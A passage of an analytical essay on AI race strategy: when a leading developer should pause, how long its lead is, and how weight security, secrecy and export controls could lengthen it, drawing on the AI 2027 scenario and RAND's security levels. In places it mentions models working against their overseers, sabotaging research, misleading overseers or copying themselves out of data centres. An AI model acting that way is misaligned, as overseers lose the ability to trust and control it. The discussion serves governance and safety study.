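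Scott Alexander reviewed the same debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He noted that nobody in it would defend the simple six-month pause that the open letter of that year requested. One alternative he described was a "surgical pause". It should come just before developers create dangerous AI, because alignment researchers do better work with more advanced models, and it should last almost exactly as long as the lead. Alexander wrote that if the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the right length seems to be 1.9999 years.

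The four decimal places are a joke about how exact the plan would have to be. Alexander acknowledged that people might not know when dangerous AI was near or how large the lead was, and said that supporters therefore advised great caution about both. If China is three to nine months behind, as the estimates for late 2026 suggest, a cautious American government would plan to pause for only three months, an eighth of the time in Alexander's example.

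Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to countries. If the United States slows down early, without an agreement strong enough to last, its lead over China shrinks. It then has less slack for alignment when AI becomes very powerful, and is less able to pause when a pause would matter. Shulman compares this to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and then facing extortion by Russia and China. He thinks smaller nuclear reductions that leave a deterrent can be a good gesture, but that evening up the AI race would give up much more.

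One objection to Shulman is that a follower that copies the leader will slow down too. Shulman accepted that this was partly true, but expected the gap to close anyway, and expected the follower to lose most of its speed early, when slowing it does less good. The delay formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. If the follower is six months behind and loses a quarter of its speed, a permanent stop 12 months before the dangerous level delays reaching that level by ten months, while a stop at the last moment delays it by six. Waiting is better only if a month of delay gained by stopping late is worth at least 1.7 months gained by stopping early. For an American company whose nearest rival depends on it very little, the two delays are nearly equal, so a late month needs to be only slightly more valuable.

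### Why a late month might be worth more

Researchers can study a failure properly only once they have a model that fails in that way. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that theorising about alignment before there were interesting models had produced ideas that still confused the field. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had correctly described the direction alignment research later took. Amodei's comparison with studying human psychology through bacteria supports Belrose. But the argument for waiting gets weaker as models improve. If today's models are already the "gold mine" that Amodei describes, researchers have plenty to work on, and better models would add less than they would have in 2023.

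The other reason is that AI could do much of the safety research. In Gan's example of a system 57 times too dangerous, that research takes about 17 months. With a six-month lead, researchers could halve the danger only about twice, leaving the system 14 times too dangerous. If AI made the research three times as fast, it would take just under six months. The lead would then be barely long enough, provided that researchers could trust work done by systems whose alignment was itself in doubt.

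AI also progresses more in a later month than in an earlier one. As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR, which studied Anthropic, thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

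At the top of that range, if a follower is three months behind and moving at the same tripled pace as the leader, the lead is 3 × 3 = 9 months of ordinary progress. At Epoch AI's usual 14 points a year, that is a gap of 10.5 points instead of 3.5. If the follower has too few chips to keep up and only doubles its ordinary pace, it needs four and a half months to make the same progress, so the lead is also longer in calendar time.

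Mistakes grow by the same factor, as these figures in months of ordinary progress show:

| | Ordinary pace | Three times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Progress contained in a three-month lead | 3 | 9 |
| Overshoot if the leader stops a month late | 1 | 3 |
| Follower's advantage if the leader resumes a month late | 1 | 3 |

As a rough rule, a gain of 5 points on the index doubles the length of task a model can complete. By that rule, a developer that stops a month late at the ordinary pace will have built a model that can handle tasks nearly a fifth longer than intended. At three times that pace, the tasks are about 60% longer.

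The benefit of slowing later is also less certain than the drawback. A developer that stops with a three-month lead, when capabilities research is moving at triple pace, has much better models to work with but still only three months on the calendar, so a four-month laboratory trial will not finish in time. The lead allows nine months' worth of safety research only if that research has sped up as much as capabilities research. The faster pace, however, directly increases the overshoot if the developer stops late.

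### Plan C

The surgical pause has become part of a broader strategy. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by the political will they need and the time they provide. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C needs only a leading company willing to use its lead of two to nine months to prevent misalignment. The company would aim to hand work over to AI quickly, even if the result is "janky". Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on the problem with little support or computing power from the company.

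Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) uses the labels more loosely. His Plan A covers any attempt at a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. His Plan C, which takes in most of Greenblatt's B, C and D, is for a world where that attempt fails and the race goes on. It works as follows:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Close to superintelligence, they agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. If only one such company is in front, it pauses alone.
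3. They use the time, and their nearly superintelligent models, for alignment research.
4. At the last possible moment before a less careful company catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

Alexander calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right. Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought a global pause unlikely and expected to need something like Plan C. ChatGPT then alarmed the public and made a global pause look more achievable. Alexander still prefers Plan A, but thinks its supporters have become too willing to give up the fallback for little or no improvement in the chance of a global pause.

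Anthropic's safety policy commits it to delay if it has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) says the company's behaviour points to a fuller strategy, in which Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, uses its lead to work on alignment, and then completes the intelligence explosion. The last step is a gamble on a "pivotal act", a single use of AI that makes the world lastingly safe. Anthropic has not adopted this description. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed, but grants that it is one of the few fully worked-out plans and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

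### Recognising the moment

Plan C works only if the companies can tell when they are close to the dangerous point. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. In his view, Amodei's first proposal for pacing amounts to slowing to about 50 km/h when the driver should stop. After reading the second proposal, he put the figure at 85 km/h.

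*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects waiting, because researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. It proposes setting conservative limits early. It adds that stopping late is harder to enforce, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as further training. A model that can automate AI research could also find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

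In Gan's model of safety limits, a useful pause must begin before the monthly danger exceeds the limit, last long enough to make the rest of development safe, and end before the lead runs out. In one case, where development takes 18 months at full speed, a pause can start at any time before month 17.2, after which the danger has already passed the limit. A developer that waited for the best possible models before pausing would have to stop about three and a half weeks before the end, and misjudging the timing by a month could make the pause too late. The model doesn't always favour an early pause, though, because a safety limit can make the best starting date earlier or later.

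Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, even with good data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR, which saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data, thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this judgement on November 5, almost four months later. The nearest American rival is about seven weeks behind, so a developer that took that long to recognise its cue to slow down would have lost its lead twice over.

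The same week, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of improvement. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's research that the company had already crossed it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold is one of the two tests for a "highly capable" model, so whether Anthropic has crossed it affects when its promise to spend its lead would take effect.

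In the companies' defence, an early warning is supposed to come before serious danger, and METR found no sign that this one had come too late. A developer could also set its threshold low and stop well short of the danger. But suppose a developer with a three-month lead stops six months of progress too early. Its rival catches up after three months, and if the leader then resumes, the two are level throughout the six months of progress that the leader most wanted to control. The pause still gains three months, but the leader can't spend them with nearly dangerous models.

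### Commercial pressure

A nearly superintelligent model would be the most valuable product its developer had ever built, and Plan C requires the developer to stop just as it becomes available. Alexander accepts that someone has to make sure the companies will use their lead to slow down when the time comes. In 2023 he noted that OpenAI and an earlier version of Google DeepMind had made promises of this kind, "with varying levels of believability". Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it expected to cross the next thresholds within two years, which gives little reason for more confidence in such promises.

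The forum post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) points out that the companies released several stronger models soon after agreeing on the need to slow down. This is fairly weak evidence, because pacing as Amodei defines it allows progress to continue and the companies had probably already trained those models. Irving's observation that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence is more damaging. He was writing about promises to pause if others do, but the evidence that superintelligence is close would probably be ambiguous too.

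Ending the pause could be just as difficult. Belrose warned in 2023 that a pause by some countries would be hard to lift gradually, because political pressure would grow as the others caught up. Under Plan C, the companies would be deciding whether a superintelligence was safe to release in the last weeks before a rival overtook them. They would also have more chips than when they stopped. Alexander raised this as a problem with the simple pause, since AI could improve in one sudden jump when companies started using the new chips. After a late pause, the jump would come when models were already close to the dangerous level.

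### The cost of staying ahead

Getting further ahead may also bring the danger closer, but not if the rival's schedule stays the same and the leader spends its whole lead pausing. Suppose a leader would reach the dangerous point in month 12 and its rival in month 13. If the leader works harder and gets there in month 10, while the rival still arrives in month 13, the leader can pause for three months instead of one. The dangerous system then appears in month 13, as it would have if the leader had paused on its original schedule.

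But if the rival copies the leader's work or raises more money to keep up, and so arrives in month 11, the leader's lead is still one month, and the danger comes two months sooner for everyone. The effort can be a mistake even if the rival speeds up by less than that. If it arrives in month 12, the leader gains a month with near-dangerous models, but the rest of the world loses a month of preparation. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more a late month is worth than an early one.

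According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks people who want the leaders to stop now rely partly on the assumption that racing uses up valuable time. Mowshowitz defends that assumption. The evidence on how much followers depend on leaders supports it most clearly for Chinese followers, which learn from American models on a large scale. American rivals probably learn less from any one leader, but they have strong reasons to respond to its releases by spending more.

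### How small the lead may be

CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month to spend. That is shorter than both the seven-week central estimate for the leading American companies and the two-month minimum of Greenblatt's Plan C. But it is quite possible, since Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index in late October. Even at three times the usual pace, researchers would make only three months of ordinary progress in a month, and they would need most of it to test the new model and work out what was wrong with it.

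A joint pause would give Plan C more time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together were about four months ahead of Meta on the June scores. To use those months, all three would have to take alignment seriously enough to stop at the same time, and trust each other not to use the pause to get ahead. Anyone who agrees with Lifland that even the longer American lead over China is far too short has little reason to save the lead for later.

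### When every side reasons the same way

Vitalik Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He compares it to a belligerent message from an American technology entrepreneur and argues that, despite the very different tone, the two amount to much the same plan. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we must build it first.

Buterin's test is a version of the Golden Rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A Chinese developer that considers itself the careful one could adopt Plan C unchanged, and so could each of the American companies that distrust one another. Buterin suspects that most conflicts are like this, with each side having equally good grounds for believing that it is right. In response, he cites Alexander's own earlier praise of logical debate, which Alexander valued because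 it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks a lead in AI is like violence in this respect.

In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he also prefers bargaining, and rejects surrender only when people have tried their hardest to make a deal and failed. He accepts the risk that the companies most concerned with alignment will fail to arrange a pause among themselves. Besides his comparisons with elections and war, he gives the example of Twitter, which he hates and wishes nobody used. He stays on it because bad people would dominate the public square if good and honest people left.

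Pace answers with an example in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One country secretly builds an arsenal so that it can seize power by threatening extinction. A second country races to do the same first and plans to disempower its rival afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that disrupted the first country's plan should reward the second country or punish it too. The second country, unlike a good user on Twitter, adds to the danger it is responding to.

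Alexander's reply explains what to do once bargaining has failed, but Plan C has to begin much earlier. The careful companies must build their lead while negotiations are still possible if it is to be useful near the dangerous point, and their rivals will see that as racing. Part of the plan could still pass Buterin's test, because the world would be safer if every developer followed the rule that whoever leads must stop near the dangerous point and let outsiders check. But if every developer that considers itself careful first tried to get as far ahead as possible, they would all reach that point sooner, probably with very little lead left to use.

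## Lengthening the lead through security and secrecy

A leader that wants more time near the dangerous point can try to hold its followers back instead of racing further ahead. If the leader keeps to its own schedule and the follower arrives later, the leader can pause for longer without making the danger arrive sooner. Anthropic takes this view of the contest between the United States and China, arguing that America and its allies are already so strong that their task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

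The leader can protect its model weights, its training methods, its models' outputs, and the knowledge that a capability exists. Export controls on chips limit what a follower can do with anything it learns, but they protect none of these directly.

| Means | What it protects or limits | Part of the lag it affects | How soon it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security around the weights | Weights | Stops a thief from removing most of the lag at once | Weeks for simple limits, a year or more for the highest level | Slower research, and very expensive buildings |
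| Secrecy inside the company | Methods | The time followers need to rediscover them | Weeks for simple rules, years for isolated sites | Researchers can't easily combine ideas |
| Publishing less | Methods and news | The same, but only for future work | Months | Less outside checking |
| Limited release | Outputs | The time followers save through distillation | At once, for new models | Lost revenue and less outside testing |
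| Export controls | Followers' computing power | The time followers need for experiments and training | A year or more | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for China to make its own chips |

Securing the weights can only preserve a lead, but the other measures can lengthen it because followers learn less or work more slowly while the leader carries on.

### Five levels of security

The usual scale comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that each could probably stop. The attackers' resources in this table come from Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario:

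| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources per attack | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Strong log-ins, restricted access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, about 10 people | Few people with access, and software that makes copying difficult |
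| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, about 100 people | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. In *AI 2027*, the leading company responds to a theft by closing most of the fast connections out of its data centres, so that a thief would need more than three months to copy its new ten-terabyte model. That is about 1.3 megabytes a second, slower than many home internet connections. The company gives up fairly little by doing this because it isn't selling the model. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with ordinary use, while others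 thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impractical. They agreed most about the two lowest security levels and least about the two highest, which are the ones that matter for defending against a state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

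### What developers had reached by 2026

Companies do not publicly state their security levels (SLs), according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Most estimates therefore come from outsiders. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, thought Google might be at SL3, and expected the American leaders to reach SL3 during 2026. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most laboratories at SL2 or SL3, and warned that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

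In February 2026, Karnofsky judged that Anthropic could not protect its models against state-backed attackers within two years without something close to a pause. This is the best public evidence from inside a company, and it suggests that Anthropic was below SL4 at the time. SL5 was further off, since people were still working out what it would require. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for data centres, came out only in 2026.

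A planner should therefore assume that a determined state could steal a leading American model, though the state might fail at its first attempt or choose not to try.

### What one theft would cost

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a theft in a scenario about two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese follower DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, close to the real lag of the best Chinese developer late that year. In February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. By August DeepCent is two months behind.

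The theft removes more than four months of the lag. DeepCent briefly has OpenBrain's best model and only has to get it running. Its lag then grows again because it has fewer chips and progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace.

The delay formula used earlier shows what this does to a pause. Suppose the leader stops 12 months of progress short of the dangerous level:

| Speed the follower loses without a leader | Longest delay with a six-month lag | With a two-month lag | If a thief takes the model as the pause begins |
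|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 25% | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 14 months | 12 months |

Cutting the lag from six months to two removes four months of delay in every row, which is two-thirds of the total delay for a leader that stops at the edge of danger. The loss could be larger because a stolen model can also do research for the thief. In the scenario, even the weaker Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly half.

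The lost months matter a good deal for safety. On Gan's pessimistic assumptions, a six-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 57%, while a two-month pause reduces it only to 69%. In the scenario, the theft also affects the decision about whether to keep using a later model after researchers find evidence in September 2027 that it is working against them. A committee votes 6–4 to continue, and one of the main arguments for doing so is that DeepCent is two months behind.

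The example is fictional, and the scenario has no version without the theft. DeepCent was short of chips, so its lag might have grown beyond six months, in which case the theft shortened the lead by more than four months. The lag might also have shrunk as China concentrated its chips and researchers in one national project. In either case, the months a thief saves reduce the time the leader has left for a pause by the same amount.

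A pause also makes theft more attractive, because a stolen model stays close to the frontier for longer. Dean's standard for protecting weights requires a 95% chance of holding out against an attack for two months. If each two-month period carries the same independent risk, a leader that only just meets the standard faces about a 14% chance of theft during a six-month pause.

Preventing a theft can be worth as much as a fairly strict slowdown. If a theft like the one in the scenario has a 50% chance of happening, the average lead available for a pause falls from six months to four, so complete protection is worth two months. The AI Futures Project estimates that making every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would delay full automation of AI research by about the same amount. Unlike the waiting period, though, protection doesn't itself slow development. It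 only gives the leader two more months that it could use to pause.

### Training methods

A useful idea may take up less than a page. Dean assumes that a thief who wants the latest methods needs only one kilobyte of the most valuable notes each month, compared with two terabytes for a model's weights. That is one two-billionth as much data, although Dean describes it as a millionth. No limit on outgoing data could stop so small a leak. A visitor could photograph the notes on a screen, and an employee could remember them.

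In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and extended RAND's five levels to methods. The paper lists 44 ways methods can leak or be stolen, but the experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal something in conversation or a conference talk. Workshop participants said even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models are built, could leak through an overheard phone call.

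Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, letting each person know only part of what the company knows. At the second level, teams follow an informal rule of sharing sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments and checks on insiders. At the fourth, staff work in shielded, soundproofed rooms, report their personal relationships and accept limits on foreign travel. At the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies can probably start on the first three levels right away, but that parts of the last two could take years and need government help.

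AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so keeping research in strict compartments would slow the leader as well as its rivals. Someone who wants the leader to slow down may not mind, but secrecy that slows both sides equally doesn't lengthen the lead.

A company that let fewer people know its secrets would still need much better vetting to prevent leaks. Dean expected about 2,000 employees of the leading company to have access to its most important methods in 2026, and assumed that 1% of them, or 20 people, would be leaking to a foreign state. If the company cut the number with access to 200 and the rate stayed the same, the chance that at least one was leaking would still be 87%. With 100 people, it would be 63%. In *AI 2027*, one Chinese spy keeps passing on methods even after the company requires security clearances, until the government catches the spy through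 wiretaps in August 2027.

AI could make compartments easier to maintain, because fewer people need to know how everything works once models do most of the research. But an assistant that can search all of a company's code may show a researcher something from another compartment, and a model trained on the company's methods may reveal them to whoever steals it.

Followers can also discover methods independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a method stays valuable, which depends partly on how long others take to find it. They expect this to range from weeks to years. DeepSeek published its own way of training a reasoning model only about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. *AI 2027* points out that OpenAI's real lead was probably longer, since it had been working on o1 for many months before the release.

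Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if a follower six months behind stole all of the leader's methods, it could train an equally good model with about 40% less computing power than before, as if it had 1.7 times as many chips. That would help a Chinese developer a great deal but still leave it well short of a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times its computing power.

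### Withholding a model

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale. Its private lead was therefore longer than public rankings showed.

Restricting access to Mythos denied rivals an easy way to train on its outputs, but it did not keep the model's importance secret. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model had transformed cybersecurity and proved that AI models "are now tools of global and national strategic consequence". Any government that had doubted this could draw the same conclusion. Anthropic could have kept the capability secret only by saying nothing, which would have left people who defend computer systems without a warning.

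A company also gains little time if it alone withholds its best model. If a follower gets at most 10% of its speed from any one American company, losing all of that help would set it back by no more than about 1.2 months each year. Withholding new models removes only part of the help, and the follower can still learn from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's older models. If all three companies withheld their best models, the effect would be larger, but each would give up revenue that the others could capture by releasing theirs.

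Preventing misuse is a stronger reason to limit a model's release than lengthening the lead. Limited release immediately keeps a dangerous tool away from most attackers and lets the developer give selected defenders a head start. These benefits may justify restricting a model even if doing so adds nothing to the lead.

### Export controls

Amodei considers export controls on chips and chip-making equipment a major contributor to America's lead and wants the United States and its allies to tighten them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has both a commercial and a strategic interest in this policy. Kyle Chan made a more qualified case in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, attributing Chinese developers' shortage of computing power partly to the controls and partly to a lack of capital. If the Chinese state supplied the money, limiting developers' computing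 power would depend more on the controls.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. The first prediction was too optimistic about China, judging by Epoch AI's index. But even a developer that matches the leader's best model may lack the chips to run thousands of copies of it as researchers, so export controls should lengthen the lag most when AI does much of the research.

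In Gan's equations, too, a permanent stop gains far less time against a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research. The difference is only partly due to chips, but a country planning to pause should still want its rivals to be short of chips when it pauses.

Export controls on chips are slow to take effect because the chips a follower already has keep working. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s to 3 million in the year to mid-2026. Of the new chips, about 450,000 are smuggled, 250,000 are imported legally, and 800,000 are made in China. If the United States had stopped all imports, legal and smuggled, at the start of that year, China would still have ended it with 2.3 million, only 23% fewer.

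Parrack estimated that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller differences, 23% fewer chips would make Chinese research about 13% slower by the end of the year, and China would lose a little less than one month of progress over that year. The loss would grow in later years if China could not replace the missing imports. Tighter controls are therefore a reasonable way to prepare for a pause some years away, but would help little with one that starts within months.

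### A national security programme

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, Nevo argues that companies have too little reason to pay for the highest levels of security. A company suffers only a fraction of the harm that a theft could cause, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo, who was also the lead author of RAND's report on weights, found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI made no concrete security commitments for models of comparable danger.

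The proposed national effort would last two to three years and cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and counter-intelligence. American agencies would audit the companies' software, map their supply chains, help vet staff, and test defences every three months with realistic attacks. The government would first build small prototype sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these centres and operate them with private companies.

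The small sites could be particularly useful for a pause. Nevo suggests that they could provide emergency storage for a model found to be dangerous only after training. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2026, when it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

Timing is the weakest point. Dean thought that a top-priority government effort, helped by very capable AI, could take a company from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months. But Amodei warned in September that agents might be able to take over the internet in three to nine months. If he is right, even that effort would finish too late for the first such agents. Nevo presents the security programme as a way to create options, so that companies could tighten security quickly when they needed to, and argues that having these options does not in itself slow AI down. Using them might, since the strictest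 measures make research less convenient.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't respond to a danger they don't know about. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its model's dangerous abilities as a reason to withhold information from the public. It has agreed to show new models to the British government's AI institute before deployment, but it doesn't count internal use as deployment, so the institute doesn't see them. The public learns of a possibly misaligned model from a leaked memo. By then, the company has pushed out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they would become whistleblowers.

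Secrecy can also hide dangers from people inside the company. The scenario's inner circle includes 200 OpenBrain staff, of whom 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment. In a real case at OpenAI, the people who handled a security problem shortly before the Hugging Face attack missed the significance of what another team had already seen. Strictly limiting what each team can see would make such failures more likely, unless safety staff had access to everything.

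Another objection is that a long secret lead would leave a small group with abilities that nobody else could examine or match. Vitalik Buterin argues that AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from seeking large coalitions to favouring small ones, which trust themselves to build powerful AI before others do. Amodei wants democracies to deny chips to their adversaries, but also worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. He therefore wants checks on both, including outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. These checks would have to cover unreleased models, because under a policy of secrecy the most capable ones might never reach the market.

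A company can keep its training methods secret while disclosing what its models can do. It can give outside evaluators access inside its own offices, as OpenAI did when it let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and publish what they find about the risks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their basic security measures, which makes sense because an employee with a safe official channel has less reason to leak.

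A company could also publish its safety research and withhold its capability research. That would make rivals' systems safer without helping them catch up, but some research improves both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a major alignment technique that also made language models much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as a method that would have given a thief a lasting advantage. Publishing tests, descriptions of failures and ways to monitor models would usually give away less than publishing new ways to train them.

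### Provoking theft and sabotage

A rival that fears falling permanently behind may try to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would see another's bid for overwhelming superiority in AI as a threat to its own survival. It could escalate from spying to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They accept the need to protect weights and chips, particularly from terrorists and other rogue actors, but warn that a secretive American crash programme to build superintelligence would invite Chinese countermeasures.

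*AI 2027* contains many of the same steps. After the theft of Agent-2, the American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Later the White House asks for plans to bomb Chinese data centres. Some Chinese officials want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. Export controls add to the danger, because Chinese leaders first discuss a blockade or invasion to offset the West's advantage in chips.

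How much this matters depends on whether the rival can tell what the leader is doing and can respond. Better security makes theft and cyberattacks harder. In the scenario, American cyberattacks do little immediate damage because DeepCent has isolated its main data centre from outside networks. But a state may have only more violent options left once it can no longer steal the leader's models, and it may act on a false alarm if it can no longer see the leader's progress. Strong security is therefore safest when the leader hides its weights and methods but lets the rival learn how close the leader is to a dangerous system and whether it has stopped.

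A long lead also gives the follower a reason to negotiate. In the scenario, China is interested in an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but American officials prefer to increase their lead. The leader could offer to pause in return for limits on both sides. It would have more to offer if theft had not already erased its lead.

### Whether the leader would use the time

The leader can spend the time it gains from security and secrecy on safety, or it can use that time to improve its models and widen its lead. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain does the latter. It tightens its security after its model is stolen, continues at full speed, and later cites its remaining two-month lead as a reason not to stop.

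Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, so a longer lead would make the promise more likely to apply. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is clear, and secrecy would make that judgement harder for outsiders to check. A government could ask for more than this promise by giving companies access to secure data centres and threat intelligence on the condition that they stop at an agreed level of capability, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Nevo's programme imposes no such condition, because its purpose is to protect AI systems, not to slow their development.

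### Alongside a slowdown or instead of one

Security can replace a slowdown when the danger is that someone else will get hold of the leader's model. If a company mainly fears that criminals will use its weights to attack hospitals, and it can keep those weights safe, slowing its own research would add little protection. Security does much less against a similar system that a rival builds independently, and an open-weight release makes guarding a model pointless.

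Security cannot replace a slowdown when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Limiting outgoing data also makes it harder for a model to copy itself to other computers, but RAND's security levels describe defences against human attackers. A model working inside the company can sabotage research or mislead its overseers without sending its weights anywhere.

Security is a poor way for a single American company to gain time over its nearest rival, another American company about seven weeks behind with equally good researchers. The rival is more likely to learn from the leader's former employees, or from conversations at parties and in shared houses, than from stolen weights. Secrecy might slow it by a few weeks. For a company acting alone, security matters more as protection against China, which could otherwise use a stolen model to overtake every American developer that had slowed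 down.

For the United States as a whole, security and a slowdown work much better together. A national pause would rely on a lead of about six months over China, and one theft could remove most of it. The government should therefore have companies take quick measures, such as closing fast connections and reducing the number of people with access, before it announces a pause, because thieves would learn from the announcement which models to take. The slower work on buildings and vetting could continue during the pause, when companies would have fewer new models to protect and less reason to object that security was holding back their research.

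## Pausing alone on the condition that others follow

On the estimates used so far, a leading American company that stopped alone and permanently would gain between seven weeks and three months. If its pause led the other two leading companies to stop as well, the three could use a joint lead of about four months. If it led the US government to stop every American developer, the delay could reach nine to 18 months. A short lead therefore doesn't rule out pausing alone if the pause has a reasonable chance of changing what others do. But the pause could also change their behaviour for the worse, because it brings rivals closer to the leader.

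### When the gap narrows

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), supports this worry. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

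Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has a lead of Δ, a safety level of s and an enmity of e. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can discourage it from trying only if the second payoff is at least as large as the first, so the leader's safety level is

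s = Δ/e

or 1, if the lead is long enough for complete safety. A few examples show how the lead and the enmity work against each other:

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

A pause that halves the lead and changes nothing else halves the winner's safety. If it also halves the enmity, for example by convincing rivals that the leader isn't trying to dominate them, the risk doesn't change. More competitors raise the risk. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. These figures come from invented inputs, so only the direction of each effect is informative.

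In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They turn the difference between two states' scores into a chance of winning, using a quantity called decisiveness (m):

Chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

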